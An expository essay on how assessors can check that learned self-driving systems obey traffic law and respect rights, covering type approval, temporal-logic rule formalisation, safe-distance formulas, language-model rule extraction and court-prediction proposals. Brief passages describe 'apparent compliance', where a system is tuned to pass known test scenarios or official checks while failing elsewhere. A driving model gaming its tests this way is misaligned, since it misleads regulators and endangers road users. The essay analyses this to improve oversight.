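# Verifying that learned driving systems obey the law and respect rights

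## Learned driving systems and the bodies that assess them

A learned driving system is driving software whose behaviour comes largely from training on data rather than from rules engineers wrote by hand. Such software now drives on public roads in several countries. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had passed 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Tesla sells car owners a system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches. It was available in eight European countries in October 2026, according to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. The British company Wayve began carrying Uber passengers in London in September 2026, but drivers stayed on board, as Lewis noted in *Uber just launched the UK's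 first autonomous rides in London* (2026).

All of these cars have to obey traffic law. For human driving, states check this with one set of rules for the vehicle and another for the driver. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental body of 69 countries, concludes that neither set fits a car driven by software. The software is both a component and a driver, so an assessor, meaning anyone outside the developer who judges compliance, has to examine conduct as well as equipment.

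Regulators classify these products by who is responsible, not by how capable the software is. A driver assistance system leaves a human in charge, who must watch the road and step in when needed. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while active. Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence the company compiled for European approval, stresses that the classification reflects the intended division of responsibility and not the technology. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, use the same end-to-end FSD design that private owners have to supervise.

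### Modular and end-to-end systems

The older design is a chain of separate programs, whose stages Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. When a car comes up behind a cyclist, sensors gather images and distances, localisation fixes the car's place on a map, and perception picks out the cyclist and estimates her speed. Prediction forecasts her path over the next several seconds. Planning produces a trajectory around her, and control turns it into steering, throttle and braking commands. Engineers decide what passes from one stage to the next, such as a labelled box with a position and a speed. If the car passes too close to the cyclist, an investigator can check each stage in turn to find out whether perception missed her, prediction misjudged her path or planning left too little room.

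A modular system can still rely heavily on machine learning. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024), a study led from the European Commission's research centre, finds that AI predominates in localisation, perception and planning, plays a smaller part in control, and is used only occasionally in the layer that handles faults and logs data. Learned components can affect whether a car obeys the law even when its planner consists of hand-written rules. For example, a rule that stops the car at red lights will not work if a learned detector misses the light.

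In an end-to-end system, one trained model turns sensor input into a planned path or control commands. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two usual phases of training. In the first, imitation, the model receives recordings of human driving and predicts what the human did, and the training program adjusts the whole model to reduce the error. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model drives through rare or dangerous situations, many of them simulated, and receives rewards for good outcomes. Nebot and Berrio Perez list legality among these outcomes, along with collision avoidance, correct yielding, stability and few human interventions.

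Such a model therefore learns traffic law only indirectly. In the imitation phase, it learns the law only as far as the recorded drivers obeyed it, and imitation tends to reproduce human biases, according to the same paper. In the reinforcement phase, obeying the law competes with other aims. A developer who penalises an illegal manoeuvre lightly and a delay heavily may get a car that sometimes breaks the law to avoid a delay.

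Tesla moved to this design in 2024, when version 12 of its software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a neural network. Wayve trains a single model for the entire driving task, as described in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Mercedes-Benz plans to put Wayve's model into production cars within two years, according to *Mercedes to bring Wayve AI Driver to consumer vehicles* (Musa, 2026). Mobileye, a large supplier of driver assistance, takes a more modular approach. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes dedicated models for sensing, planning and acting, with some end-to-end learning.

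Waymo's approach is between these two. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end to end but also outputs readable items, such as objects and road elements. A separate onboard program then checks each proposed path.

The label "end-to-end" is now a poor indicator of how a driving system is designed. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call the term "increasingly overloaded". In its narrowest sense, it means a network that turns camera images directly into steering. Most recent research systems still produce intermediate outputs, such as maps, tracked objects or forecasts, and count as end-to-end because their developers train all the parts to improve the final driving plan. An assessor should therefore ask which intermediate outputs a system produces and whether the plan depends on them.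 For example, a display that shows a detected cyclist is weak evidence that the system plans around cyclists if the path would have been the same without the detection.

### Why trained weights cannot be read as rules

A neural network is a function, *f*(*x*; *w*), where *x* is the sensor input and *w* is a very long list of numbers called weights. Imitation training searches for the weights that minimize the average difference between the network's output and what human drivers did. Neither the training objective nor the resulting network contains an explicit traffic rule. In a hand-written program, an inspector can find the instruction for red lights and see when it applies. A network computes its response to a red light through a vast number of multiplications and additions, and many of the same weights also help it keep its lane or follow the car in front. Even an inspector who has every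 weight therefore has no written rule to compare with the highway code.

Understanding AI quotes Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that the company used to prefer explicit modules because they were "so much easier to debug", but found that "codifying human values was really difficult". Tesla goes further in its European submission, arguing that a network which imitates human driving is "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". This argument is only partly persuasive, because although inspectors can't find the rule in an opaque network's code, they can still measure how fast the car went.

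Competitors that sell alternatives have drawn the opposite conclusion. Waymo warns of "black box failures" in pure end-to-end designs, and Mobileye's *What are some common misconceptions in the AV industry?* calls their decisions hard to interpret, validate or modify. Waymo's remedy is the onboard layer that compares every path with physical limits and traffic law. The company describes this layer as "AI-based", so an assessor would also have to establish how reliable it is.

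Research on open-source software gives some reason to doubt that dividing a driving system into modules is enough to make it obey the law. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) tested four end-to-end research systems in simulated conflicts at junctions and merges, each designed so that a safe manoeuvre was possible. All four systems had safety problems, including crashes and traffic violations. The same method had earlier exposed crashes and violations in four modular systems. These were research autopilots, not commercial products, so the results are weak evidence of how often a Waymo or a Tesla errs. But they do suggest that readable modules mainly help an assessor locate a failure after it has happened.

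### Who assesses, and at what moment

When outside scrutiny begins depends on the legal arrangement. Under type approval, which Europe and Japan use, a manufacturer needs an authority's permission before it may sell a type of vehicle. Under self-certification, which the United States uses, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets federal vehicle standards, and the regulator acts afterwards. Traffic codes are mostly state law, so certification includes no official finding that the car's software obeys them. An approval authority can refuse permission until it has seen enough evidence, whereas an American regulator learns from real traffic, after the public has been exposed.

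The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, gave Tesla's FSD (Supervised) a provisional national approval on 10 April 2026. The RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes an assessment that took more than 18 months. The RDW carried out over 1,000 test runs on tracks and public roads, and used data from 1.8 million kilometres of European driving with the system. It checked whether Tesla's data were complete, verifiable and accurate, and its specialists reviewed the company's statistical analysis. Since the approval, it has required monthly instead of yearly reports, and it may investigate further or impose measures.

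Manufacturers and authorities partly negotiate how much the authority gets to see. In *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, Lambert (2026) describes correspondence obtained by Reuters in which Tesla pressed the RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill. Other countries do not have to accept the Dutch result as final. The Finnish agency Traficom (2026) is assessing the system's safety, paying particular attention to Finnish conditions. EU member states may vote on the system on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

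An approval authority may leave the testing to a technical service, which is a laboratory or inspection firm it has designated. The technical service examines the vehicle and its documents, and the authority then decides whether to approve the vehicle. An auditor hired by the developer sees only what the contract allows, at a time the developer chooses. Mobileye, for instance, announced in May 2026 that the German certification company TÜV SÜD had certified its safety approach for cars that drive without human supervision under set conditions. Certifying an approach does not establish how a car behaves in traffic.

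Most of a road-safety regulator's powers apply after a car is sold. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can demand documents and data, open a defect investigation and order a recall. In Europe, as Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain, the Commission and member states can retest cars from the production line, and newer rules for automated driving set requirements across a range of conditions instead of a few fixed tests. Accident investigators, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, act after a crash. They can obtain detailed evidence from it, including recordings, wreckage and testimony, but they issue recommendations and cannot withdraw a car from the road.

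Everyone else depends on what these bodies publish. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group without official powers, wrote in *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* that it had formally asked the RDW for the evidence behind its safety statement. The RDW responds to such interest in general terms, saying that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during approval and that it cannot always disclose the substance.

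### Safe, lawful and respectful of rights

Discussions of these cars often merge three claims. A safe car causes acceptably little harm over many journeys. A lawful car follows the traffic rules whenever they apply. A car that respects rights does not wrongly harm or interfere with particular people, whatever its average record.

A car that crosses a solid line to give a cyclist more room may be acting safely but, under many traffic codes, unlawfully. A car can also create danger by obeying the law, for example when it brakes sharply at the start of a lower speed limit and risks a collision with a lorry close behind.

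A fleet can crash less than human drivers overall and still fail to respect rights if it detects wheelchair users late and so puts them in more danger than before. With such cases in mind, ITF asks regulators to look beyond simple comparisons with human drivers and examine how the distribution of risk across the population changes. Obeying traffic law does not guarantee respect for rights either. A properly parked car whose cameras record everyone entering a clinic breaks no traffic rule, but it may well intrude on those people's privacy.

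In the dispute over Tesla's speed setting, evidence of safety was used in place of evidence of lawfulness. Tesla asked European regulators to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to match surrounding traffic, and supported the request with 708 samples of European driving above the limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the car went no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it. This is relevant to safety, but it cannot show that the driving was lawful, since every sample was a case of speeding.

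Authorities disagreed about this. In a statement quoted by GoAuto (2026), the Swedish Transport Administration objected that automated systems which "systematically exceed legal speed limits" risk undermining both the law and the expected safety benefit. Nedelea reports that the German transport ministry accepted an excess of up to 10%, arguing that small excesses can smooth traffic. In November the Dutch authority approved Tesla's request to lower the maximum excess to 10%. It had been 50%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). More crash data would not have settled the disagreement, which was partly about whether an automated car may break a rule that many human drivers break.

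### Apparent compliance

Even an assessor who distinguishes the three claims sees only part of what a car will do. A car shows apparent compliance when it follows a rule in every situation the assessor has checked but would break it in others it will encounter. This need not involve intent to deceive. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that a developer could tune a system to react to the standardised dummies used in official tests, while it fails to react to pedestrians with different clothing and appearance. The ITF raises the same concern about known test scenarios and recommends that authorities keep changing and randomising them.

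A change of place or software version can create the same gap. In its submission, Tesla relies heavily on collision rates from North America, where its customers drove nearly two billion miles with FSD in 2025. But the RDW has said that the American version is not comparable to the European one, and it relied on vehicles driven in Europe for its own assessment.

A useful unit for measuring compliance with a traffic rule is the encounter, an occasion when the rule applies to the car, such as when it meets a stopped school bus. In June 2026 the RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system "without any relevant incidents". That figure does not show how many encounters there were with a particular rule, how many anyone checked, or whether a violation without a crash would have counted as an incident.

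The claim that a learned driving system complies with the law covers future encounters, in other weather, in other towns and after the next software update, as well as those that someone observed. To justify that claim after seeing no violations, an assessor needs either a reason to believe that the observed encounters resemble the rest or an argument that holds for encounters nobody has observed. The assessor must first be able to tell a violation from a lawful manoeuvre, and traffic codes do not always make that easy.

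## Writing traffic law as rules a computer can check

A computer can check some traffic rules almost as written. To check a 50 km/h limit, a program needs only the car's speed and the limit on that stretch of road. The duty to keep a safe distance is harder to check. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty on which many countries base their traffic codes, describes a safe distance as one that avoids a collision if the vehicle in front brakes in an emergency, but it gives no figure in metres. Drivers, police officers and judges use their judgement to decide what distance is safe, but a program needs a number or a way to calculate one.

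A formalised rule is a legal provision rewritten in logic or code so that a program can check a recorded or planned path against it. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) formalises a set of rules for German motorways, including one on following distance, based on the statute, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and lawyers' advice.

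### From the statute to a verdict

The German road traffic regulation covers following distance and unnecessary braking in a single provision, so the researchers split it into two rules. They restated each rule in ordinary language so that lawyers could check it before anyone turned it into symbols. The restated distance rule requires a car to stay far enough behind the vehicles in its lane to avoid a collision even if one or more of them suddenly stop. If another car cuts into the gap, the car behind has a limited time to restore a safe distance.

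The next step is to define predicates, which are statements that a program can evaluate as true or false at any instant from the cars' positions and speeds. "In front" is true when the other car's rear bumper is further along the road than the follower's front bumper. "Same lane" is true when both cars overlap the same lane. "Cut in" is true when a car overlaps more than one lane, including the follower's, and is heading towards the follower's side.

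Temporal logic then combines the predicates. It adds operators for time to the "and", "not" and "if" of ordinary logic. G means "at every moment from now on", and O means "at least once in the past". Metric temporal logic, the version used here, can attach time limits to these operators. Slightly simplified, the rule becomes:

G ( same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s] (cut-in begins) ⇒ safe distance )

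Under this rule, a car must at every moment keep a safe distance from any car ahead in its lane, unless that car began to cut in during the last three seconds. The researchers chose the three-second period, which is not in the statute.

A program checks a recording by working out which predicates are true at each instant and evaluating the formula. If the gap is too short at any instant when the conditions hold, the whole path counts as a violation. The program needs no access to the driving software, so an assessor can apply the same check to a human driver, a hand-written planner or an end-to-end system.

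### How far is a safe distance?

The formula still contains the predicate "safe distance", which needs a definition. Suppose the leader brakes as hard as it can and the follower, after a reaction time, does the same. The follower has to stop before it reaches the point where the leader stops, so the gap must be larger than

d = v·t + v²/(2a) − u²/(2b)

Here *v* and *u* are the speeds of the follower and the leader, *a* and *b* are their braking rates, and *t* is the follower's reaction time. The first term is the distance the follower covers before it brakes, the second is its braking distance, and the third is the leader's braking distance.

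Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) follows another at 25 m/s (90 km/h), and the follower's reaction time is one second. If both cars can brake at 8 m/s², the required gap is 30 + 56 − 39, or about 47 m. If the follower can brake at only 6 m/s², the gap rises to about 66 m. The Convention gives neither braking rate, so the same recorded driving, with a gap of 55 m, is lawful on the first assumption and unlawful on the second.

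Chinese law does set a minimum following distance of 100 m on expressways at speeds above 100 km/h, according to an article of the law cited in *No driver, No Regulation?* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which turns Chinese traffic rules into code. The table applies several sets of assumptions to the same two cars.

| Assumptions | Required gap | Verdict on a 55 m gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s reaction, both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 47 m | Lawful |
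| 1 s reaction, follower brakes at 6 m/s², leader at 8 m/s² | 66 m | Unlawful |
| 1 s reaction, both cars brake at 6 m/s² | 53 m | Lawful |
| 0.3 s reaction, follower brakes at 10 m/s², leader at 10.5 m/s² (the values of Maierhofer and colleagues) | 24 m | Lawful |
| Fixed distance under the Chinese expressway rule | 100 m | Unlawful |

A mathematical proof can at least show that a checker calculates correctly. In *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff (2016) used Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof, to prove that their checker returns "safe" exactly when the two cars would not collide under emergency braking. This version assumed that the following car reacts instantly. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) added a reaction time in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*.

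Their proofs also cover a case that the simple formula gets wrong. If the follower has stronger brakes than the leader, it may hit the leader while both are still moving, even with a gap that would let it stop behind the leader's final position. Suppose the follower brakes at 8 m/s² and the leader at only 4 m/s², with the same speeds and reaction time as before. The simple formula gives a gap of 8 m. But the follower gains 7 m on the leader while reacting and another 10 m before their speeds match, so it needs a gap of 17 m. The checker uses a different formula for such cases.

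A proof of this kind shows that the arithmetic is correct for given braking rates and reaction times, but it cannot show which values a court or regulator should assume for a loaded car on a wet road.

### Human drivers under the formalised rules

Researchers have checked recordings of ordinary traffic against these rules and found that many human drivers break them. Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from recordings of German motorways that lasted several seconds each. About 63% kept a safe distance, about 78% kept to the speed limit, and only 37% obeyed every rule tested. The distance rule was lenient because it assumed very strong brakes and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds.

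Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff ran their checker on 45 minutes of traffic on US Highway 101 and found a safe distance in 99.74% of 3.9 million data points. This differs greatly from the German result, partly because of the assumption of instant reactions and partly because the American figure counts data points while the German one counts drivers. The American recording has ten data points per second, so a driver who follows too closely for one second out of twenty adds 10 unsafe points and 190 safe ones. The German method counts that driver as a violator. An assessor who receives a compliance rate from a developer should therefore first ask what the developer counted.

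Measurement error adds to the uncertainty. When the American checker allowed for the largest error the researchers tried, it could prove only 91% of the data points safe. For the other 9%, the data were often too imprecise for the checker to decide whether there was a violation.

A formula can also count a car as compliant when the rule never applied to it, because in logic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. All the German vehicles passed the rule about leaving a corridor for emergency vehicles in congestion because the situation never arose. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) extended the method to junctions and found that about 90% of vehicles obeyed the stop-sign rule, but most of them never passed a stop sign. If only one vehicle in five had passed one, for example, half of those would have broken the rule,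 so an assessor needs to count how many vehicles each rule applied to.

Most drivers who failed at stop signs rolled slowly across the line, and some stopped on the line or just beyond it. The formula required drivers to stop for three seconds within a metre of the line, and the researchers chose both figures. A driver who stopped for two seconds would fail, but a police officer might well see no offence.

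A model trained by imitation learns from drivers like these. If most drivers break at least one rule within a few seconds, a model's similarity to them is poor evidence that it obeys the law. But a formula may be stricter than the law, so an assessor can't treat every violation of a formula as an offence.

### Words that need judgement

Lawyers call a term open-textured when applying it takes judgement in each case. "Reasonable" and "due care" are typical examples, and traffic codes contain many less obvious ones.

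Under German law, a driver who has overtaken another vehicle must return to the right-hand lane "as soon as possible". Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues first wrote this as a formula requiring the car to move back at the exact moment the gap becomes large enough. In a simulated overtaking manoeuvre, an automated controller failed this test because it did not move back at the first safe instant. It passed a weaker formula, which allows the car to move back only if the gap is large enough. But a car that stays in the fast lane forever also satisfies the weaker formula, so the requirement to return "as soon as possible" is lost. A time limit would be a sensible compromise, but someone has to decide how long it should be.

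Court decisions can narrow the choice. The same provision forbids endangering following traffic when pulling out. German courts have accepted that a following driver may have to slow down, provided the driver can do so safely and without a collision. The researchers used these decisions to interpret "endangered" as a failure to leave a safe distance, but the legal commentary they cite gives no fixed value for that distance.

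Where the law gave no number, Yu and colleagues took one from the behaviour of drivers. Under Chinese law, a car changing lanes must not affect traffic in the other lane. In recordings of Chinese highways, drivers typically moved over when the car behind was 14 to 20 m away, and most of those cars then braked only gently, so the researchers set the minimum gap at 14 m. They also allowed a car to straddle a lane line for up to six seconds, because 99.92% of lane changes took less time than that.

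Thresholds of this kind are easy to justify statistically, but they automatically make common behaviour lawful. They also depend on where the recordings were made, and these recordings included congested stretches with slow traffic. At 110 km/h, a car covers 14 m in less than half a second, so the same threshold would permit dangerous lane changes on a fast road. The journal version of the work, *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), calls the ambiguity of such thresholds a significant challenge for regulating self-driving vehicles.

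One way to handle this uncertainty is to report a margin instead of a yes or no. Signal temporal logic, a related notation, does this (see the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025). In the example above, the follower at 55 m has a margin of plus 8 m under one assumption and minus 11 m under another. An assessor could run each rule with every defensible threshold, accept the verdicts that never change and give the rest to a human reviewer. This works less well for general standards, such as the "competent and careful driver" that some approval rules use as a benchmark, because nobody has listed the quantities that make a driver careful.

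### Exceptions and conflicts

Exceptions that the law spells out are fairly easy to formalise, since they become extra conditions. Drivers on German motorways generally may not go faster than the traffic to their left. Maierhofer and colleagues' formula includes exceptions for cars on an access ramp, for lanes separated by a broad line, and for slow or queuing traffic on the left. In the last case, the car may go up to 20 km/h faster.

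Exceptions that everyone takes for granted cause more trouble. Chinese expressways have minimum speeds, which reach 110 km/h in the fastest lane of a wide road. The monitor built by Yu and colleagues recorded many violations of these minimums in congestion, where drivers could not go any faster. The researchers suggest that a later version should cancel these violations. The German junction rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists and signals from police officers, so a car could obey all of them and still fail to give way to a cyclist.

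Sometimes a car cannot obey every rule at once. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a broken-down vehicle that blocks the lane. The car can stay in its lane and stop making progress, or leave the lane to get past. Engineers often cannot list every such situation in advance, so they usually give the planner a way to compare violations.

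The most common way to compare paths is to give each rule violation a weight and add up the results. According to Halder and colleagues, suitable weights vary greatly between situations and are hard to tune. With badly chosen weights, a long enough delay could outweigh a collision. Lexicographic planning avoids this by ranking the rules. It compares paths on the most important rule first and considers a lower rule only if the paths are equal on all the higher ones.

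Suppose violations run from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), and the ranking puts collisions first, lane-keeping second and delay third. Waiting behind the broken-down vehicle scores 0, 0, 3, and driving around it scores 0, 1, 0. Waiting is the better choice because the two options tie on collisions and waiting scores lower on lane-keeping. If delay ranks above lane-keeping, the scores become 0, 3, 0 and 0, 0, 1, and driving around is the better choice. Halder and colleagues pack such scores into one number, with the most important rule in the leading position, so that a standard optimisation program can search for the smallest. In the first ranking, this amounts to comparing 3 for waiting with 10 for driving around.

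A rulebook is a more flexible version of the same idea that lets engineers leave some rules unranked against each other. This avoids arbitrary rankings, but it may leave the planner with several paths and no basis for choosing between them.

An assessor can read the developer's priorities from a ranking, but not from trained weights. But the ranking also determines whether the car in the example blocks the road or crosses the line, and the traffic code may not contain any such ranking. The assessor also needs evidence that no fully lawful path was available, because otherwise a developer could excuse almost any violation as the lesser evil.

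### Who decides what the rule means

Traffic law differs between places in how it defines rules as well as in the numbers it sets. Yu and colleagues argue that most codes restrict the same kinds of behaviour and differ mainly in their thresholds, so one digital framework could serve many countries. This is plausible for speed limits but less convincing for following distance, which is calculated from braking under the Vienna Convention's definition but fixed under the Chinese expressway rule. The law also changes over time, so an assessor needs the rules that were in force when the drive took place.

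A court has the authority to choose between interpretations, but only in the case before it and usually long after the drive. Researchers and developers can choose any values they like, but their choices are not legally binding. Mobileye, for example, developed a widely studied set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019) translated these rules into temporal logic in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles* and found few violations in the traffic scenarios they selected. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff object that the rules have no legal basis because they do not derive from any national law.

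A regulator could settle many of these questions by publishing an official digital version of the traffic code, with thresholds and rankings, and judging every developer by it. The best argument for this is that developers' results would be comparable. Without an official code, a developer that assumes fast reactions and strong brakes can report few violations, while a competitor with more cautious assumptions reports many for identical driving. Yu and colleagues call for one standard for all automated vehicles. Publishing the code would also let the public criticise its assumptions. Rizaldi and Immler (2020) showed that this is technically feasible by publishing their safe-distance proof in an open archive under a free licence. Manas and colleagues report that the US Federal Highway Administration began developing a prototype database of traffic regulations in 2021, and that other researchers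 have proposed a machine-readable "Digital Highway Code".

There are serious objections to an official code. A regulator that fixes a braking rate is in effect making law, and courts may not accept its choice, so a car could pass the official check and still be at fault in court. A mistake in the code would affect every developer at once, and nobody has tested the existing formulas enough to rule mistakes out. *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* states that earlier formalisations "lack verification information". Developers could also train models to pass the official check, as they can with known test scenarios, and a model rewarded for passing might learn to drive at the very edge of each tolerance.

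An official code seems worthwhile for rules about measurable things, such as distances, speeds and stops. Developers already have to choose numbers for these, and it is better for a public body to choose them openly. Dutch and German authorities already set such numbers one product at a time, for example by letting Tesla's system exceed the speed limit by up to 10%. Courts should treat the code's results as evidence and be able to overrule them, and human reviewers should still judge whether a car drove with due care.

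The remaining objection is that writing the rules takes a lot of work. Yu and colleagues had to divide the 25 articles on driving motor vehicles in one Chinese regulation into more than 90 clauses. Each amendment and each additional country adds to the work.

### Deriving the rules with a language model

Language models might do much of this work. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (April 2026), Jian, Yu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They divided five Chinese legal documents into 310 provisions and drew up 227 tags for features of a traffic scene, such as "T-intersection". The model first had to identify when each provision applies by choosing the tags that belong to it.

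Initially, the model found 96% of the correct tags, but only 19% of the tags it assigned were correct. For instance, it tended to tag any provision mentioning traffic lights as being about an intersection. The researchers then trained a short prompt for each tag, without changing the model itself. With these prompts, the model still found 95% of the correct tags, and 76% of the tags it assigned were correct. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.804.

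The second task was to work out what a driver must and must not do in a given scene. The researchers reduced 5,897 recorded Chinese scenarios to 896 distinct combinations of tags. For each combination, a program retrieved every provision whose tags all appeared in it, and the model extracted the requirements from those provisions. Measured against requirements the researchers had derived by hand, the results scored 0.733 for mandatory and 0.772 for prohibited behaviour, while the best competing methods scored 0.364 and 0.390.

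The scores measure how many words the model's text shares with the researchers' text. Suppose the correct requirement is "keep 100 metres from the vehicle ahead" and the model writes "keep 50 metres from the vehicle ahead". Six of the seven words match, so the answer scores 0.86, above both averages, even though it halves the legal distance. A correct requirement in different words could score much lower. So although both averages are about three quarters, the experiment does not show what share of the requirements were right.

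The errors in the first task, where about a quarter of the chosen tags were wrong on average, are easier to interpret. Suppose a ban on overtaking applies on all narrow roads, and the model wrongly adds the tag "intersection". A program that relies on the tags will then retrieve the ban only at intersections and miss illegal overtaking elsewhere. If the model instead omits a tag, the program will apply the rule where it does not belong and report violations that never happened. An assessor would probably notice these false reports because developers would dispute them, but nobody is likely to dispute a clean record that results from a missing rule.

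With error rates like these, an assessor should not use the model's output as a legal standard without review, even though the team has already used its method to monitor 20 vehicles in a field trial. Larger models would probably do better, but an assessor would still need a count of legal errors instead of a word-overlap score. The method looks much more promising as a way to produce a first draft. Lawyers can read 310 provisions with their tags and correct any errors before anyone uses them to judge a car, and then review only the provisions that change.

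## Which rights a car can violate, and what would show it

A car that obeys traffic law can still violate people's rights. Most of the rights at stake on the road are negative rights, which protect a person from harm or interference but do not entitle anyone to a service. A car cannot have duties, so an assessor has to identify which state, manufacturer or operator has the duty that corresponds to each right.

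### Who owes what

The right to life primarily binds states. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state must take reasonable precautions against lethal dangers it knows or ought to know about, including dangers on the road. It does not have to ban driving just because driving is dangerous, so a traffic death does not by itself prove that the state violated the right. There would be stronger evidence of a violation if an authority approved a car, or left it on the road, despite a known danger that it could have reduced.

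Manufacturers and operators owe their duty of care mainly under ordinary negligence, product liability and criminal law. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, give the example of a car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian while its only occupant sleeps in a seat designed for napping. A human driver who did this would normally count as negligent for breaking the traffic law. Writing mainly about US law, they propose holding the software to the same standard and making the manufacturer liable for its negligence. A good overall record would be no defence, even if the cars had saved 1,000 lives. To establish a violation, an assessor needs recordings of the event and evidence of what the manufacturer knew beforehand.

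Unequal treatment can wrong people even without a crash. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an American study of human drivers in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer to cross than white pedestrians. People who wait longer may lose patience and take more risks. States have to protect people from discrimination, but countries differ in how far that duty applies to a private company's car on the street. The relevant data are how far away the car detects people in each group, how often it yields to them and how long they wait. A company that never records which group a pedestrian belongs to cannot calculate these figures.

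A robotaxi's cameras film people on the street whether or not they agree to it. European data protection law puts duties on whoever decides why and how to use the footage, which is usually the manufacturer or operator. The state also has duties if the police ask for recordings. A car needs to see the street to drive, so violations are more likely to occur afterwards, when a company keeps footage longer than it needs to, identifies people or uses the recordings for something unrelated. To detect these violations, an assessor would need deletion records, a list of the events that trigger an upload, and logs of who viewed or received each clip, because watching the car drive would not reveal them.

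The right to privacy can conflict with equal treatment, because a company that wants to check whether its cars yield equally to everyone has to label people in its footage by age, skin tone or disability. One compromise is to have an independent body label a limited sample and publish only the totals.

The right to an explanation or a remedy after harm is at least partly a positive right, because others have to provide it. The state has to provide courts and workable liability rules, while the manufacturer or operator usually holds the evidence and may have to pay. The right fails if an injured person cannot find out what the car did, or if every possible defendant can blame another. Koopman and Widen want victims to be able to bring ordinary negligence claims, which they consider cheaper and more efficient than product liability suits for routine accidents. The best data on this right come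 from claims, and include how many injured people asked for the recordings, how many received them, and how long compensation took.

### Predicting what a court would decide

Rights are much more abstract than speed limits. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes to make them precise by defining an AI system's behaviour as respecting human rights if and only if a designated adjudication system, such as a court, would judge that it does. An international convention would list the protected rights. The adjudicator would decide which rights a case involves, whether the system interfered with them, and whether the law justified the interference. The paper limits its proposal to negative rights because countries agree on these more readily, and because it makes little sense to require every AI system to provide health care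 or pensions.

This definition turns compliance into a prediction task. Given a planned action and a description of the situation, a model estimates the probability that the adjudicator would find a violation. *Narrow Rules are not Enough* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), a shorter version of the argument by the same two researchers, suggests splitting the task in two. A car about to overtake a cyclist would first predict what the manoeuvre might do to her, and then how a court would judge that outcome.

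The car then uses the estimate as a penalty when it plans. Let *R* be the largest reward that a trip can earn and *p* the highest tolerable risk of a violation. Bajgar and Horenovsky set the penalty for a violation at *R*/*p*. Suppose a trip can earn at most 100 points and the tolerable risk of killing someone is one in a million. The penalty for a death is then 100 million points. A plan with a risk of two in a million has an expected penalty of 200 points, which is more than any trip can earn, so it is never worthwhile. A plan with a risk of one in ten million has an expected penalty of 10 points, so the car will choose it only if the plan gains more than 10 points.

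Rights therefore rule out any risk above the threshold, while the planner weighs smaller risks against its other goals. Some threshold is necessary because every trip carries some risk, and a planner that put avoiding any risk of death above everything else would never start a trip.

An adjudicator would rule on few cases, and mostly after someone has been harmed. Bajgar and Horenovsky expect this, so they want most of the training examples to come from other sources, including existing case law, human feedback on hypothetical behaviour, and private firms that predict rulings much as company lawyers do today. The adjudicator could also give advisory opinions on unclear questions. The trained model would assess plans before the car carries them out, so even rulings made after a harm could prevent later violations.

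This is a reasonable answer for situations that lawyers find easy. But the car would then mostly follow the opinions of firms that its developer may be paying, and an assessor would have few real rulings to check those opinions against. Bajgar and Horenovsky accept that these firms would need strict oversight. The rulings would also be a skewed sample, because people go to court over injuries but not over waiting too long at the kerb.

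A second learned model is also no easier to inspect than the first. Bajgar and Horenovsky treat it as a black box and rely on other safeguards. They want its estimates to be well calibrated, so that about 1% of the plans it rates at a 1% risk are violations. When the model is unsure, the system should choose an option people have approved before, or ask a human. They also hope interpretability research will make it possible to translate a system's plans into a form that others can judge.

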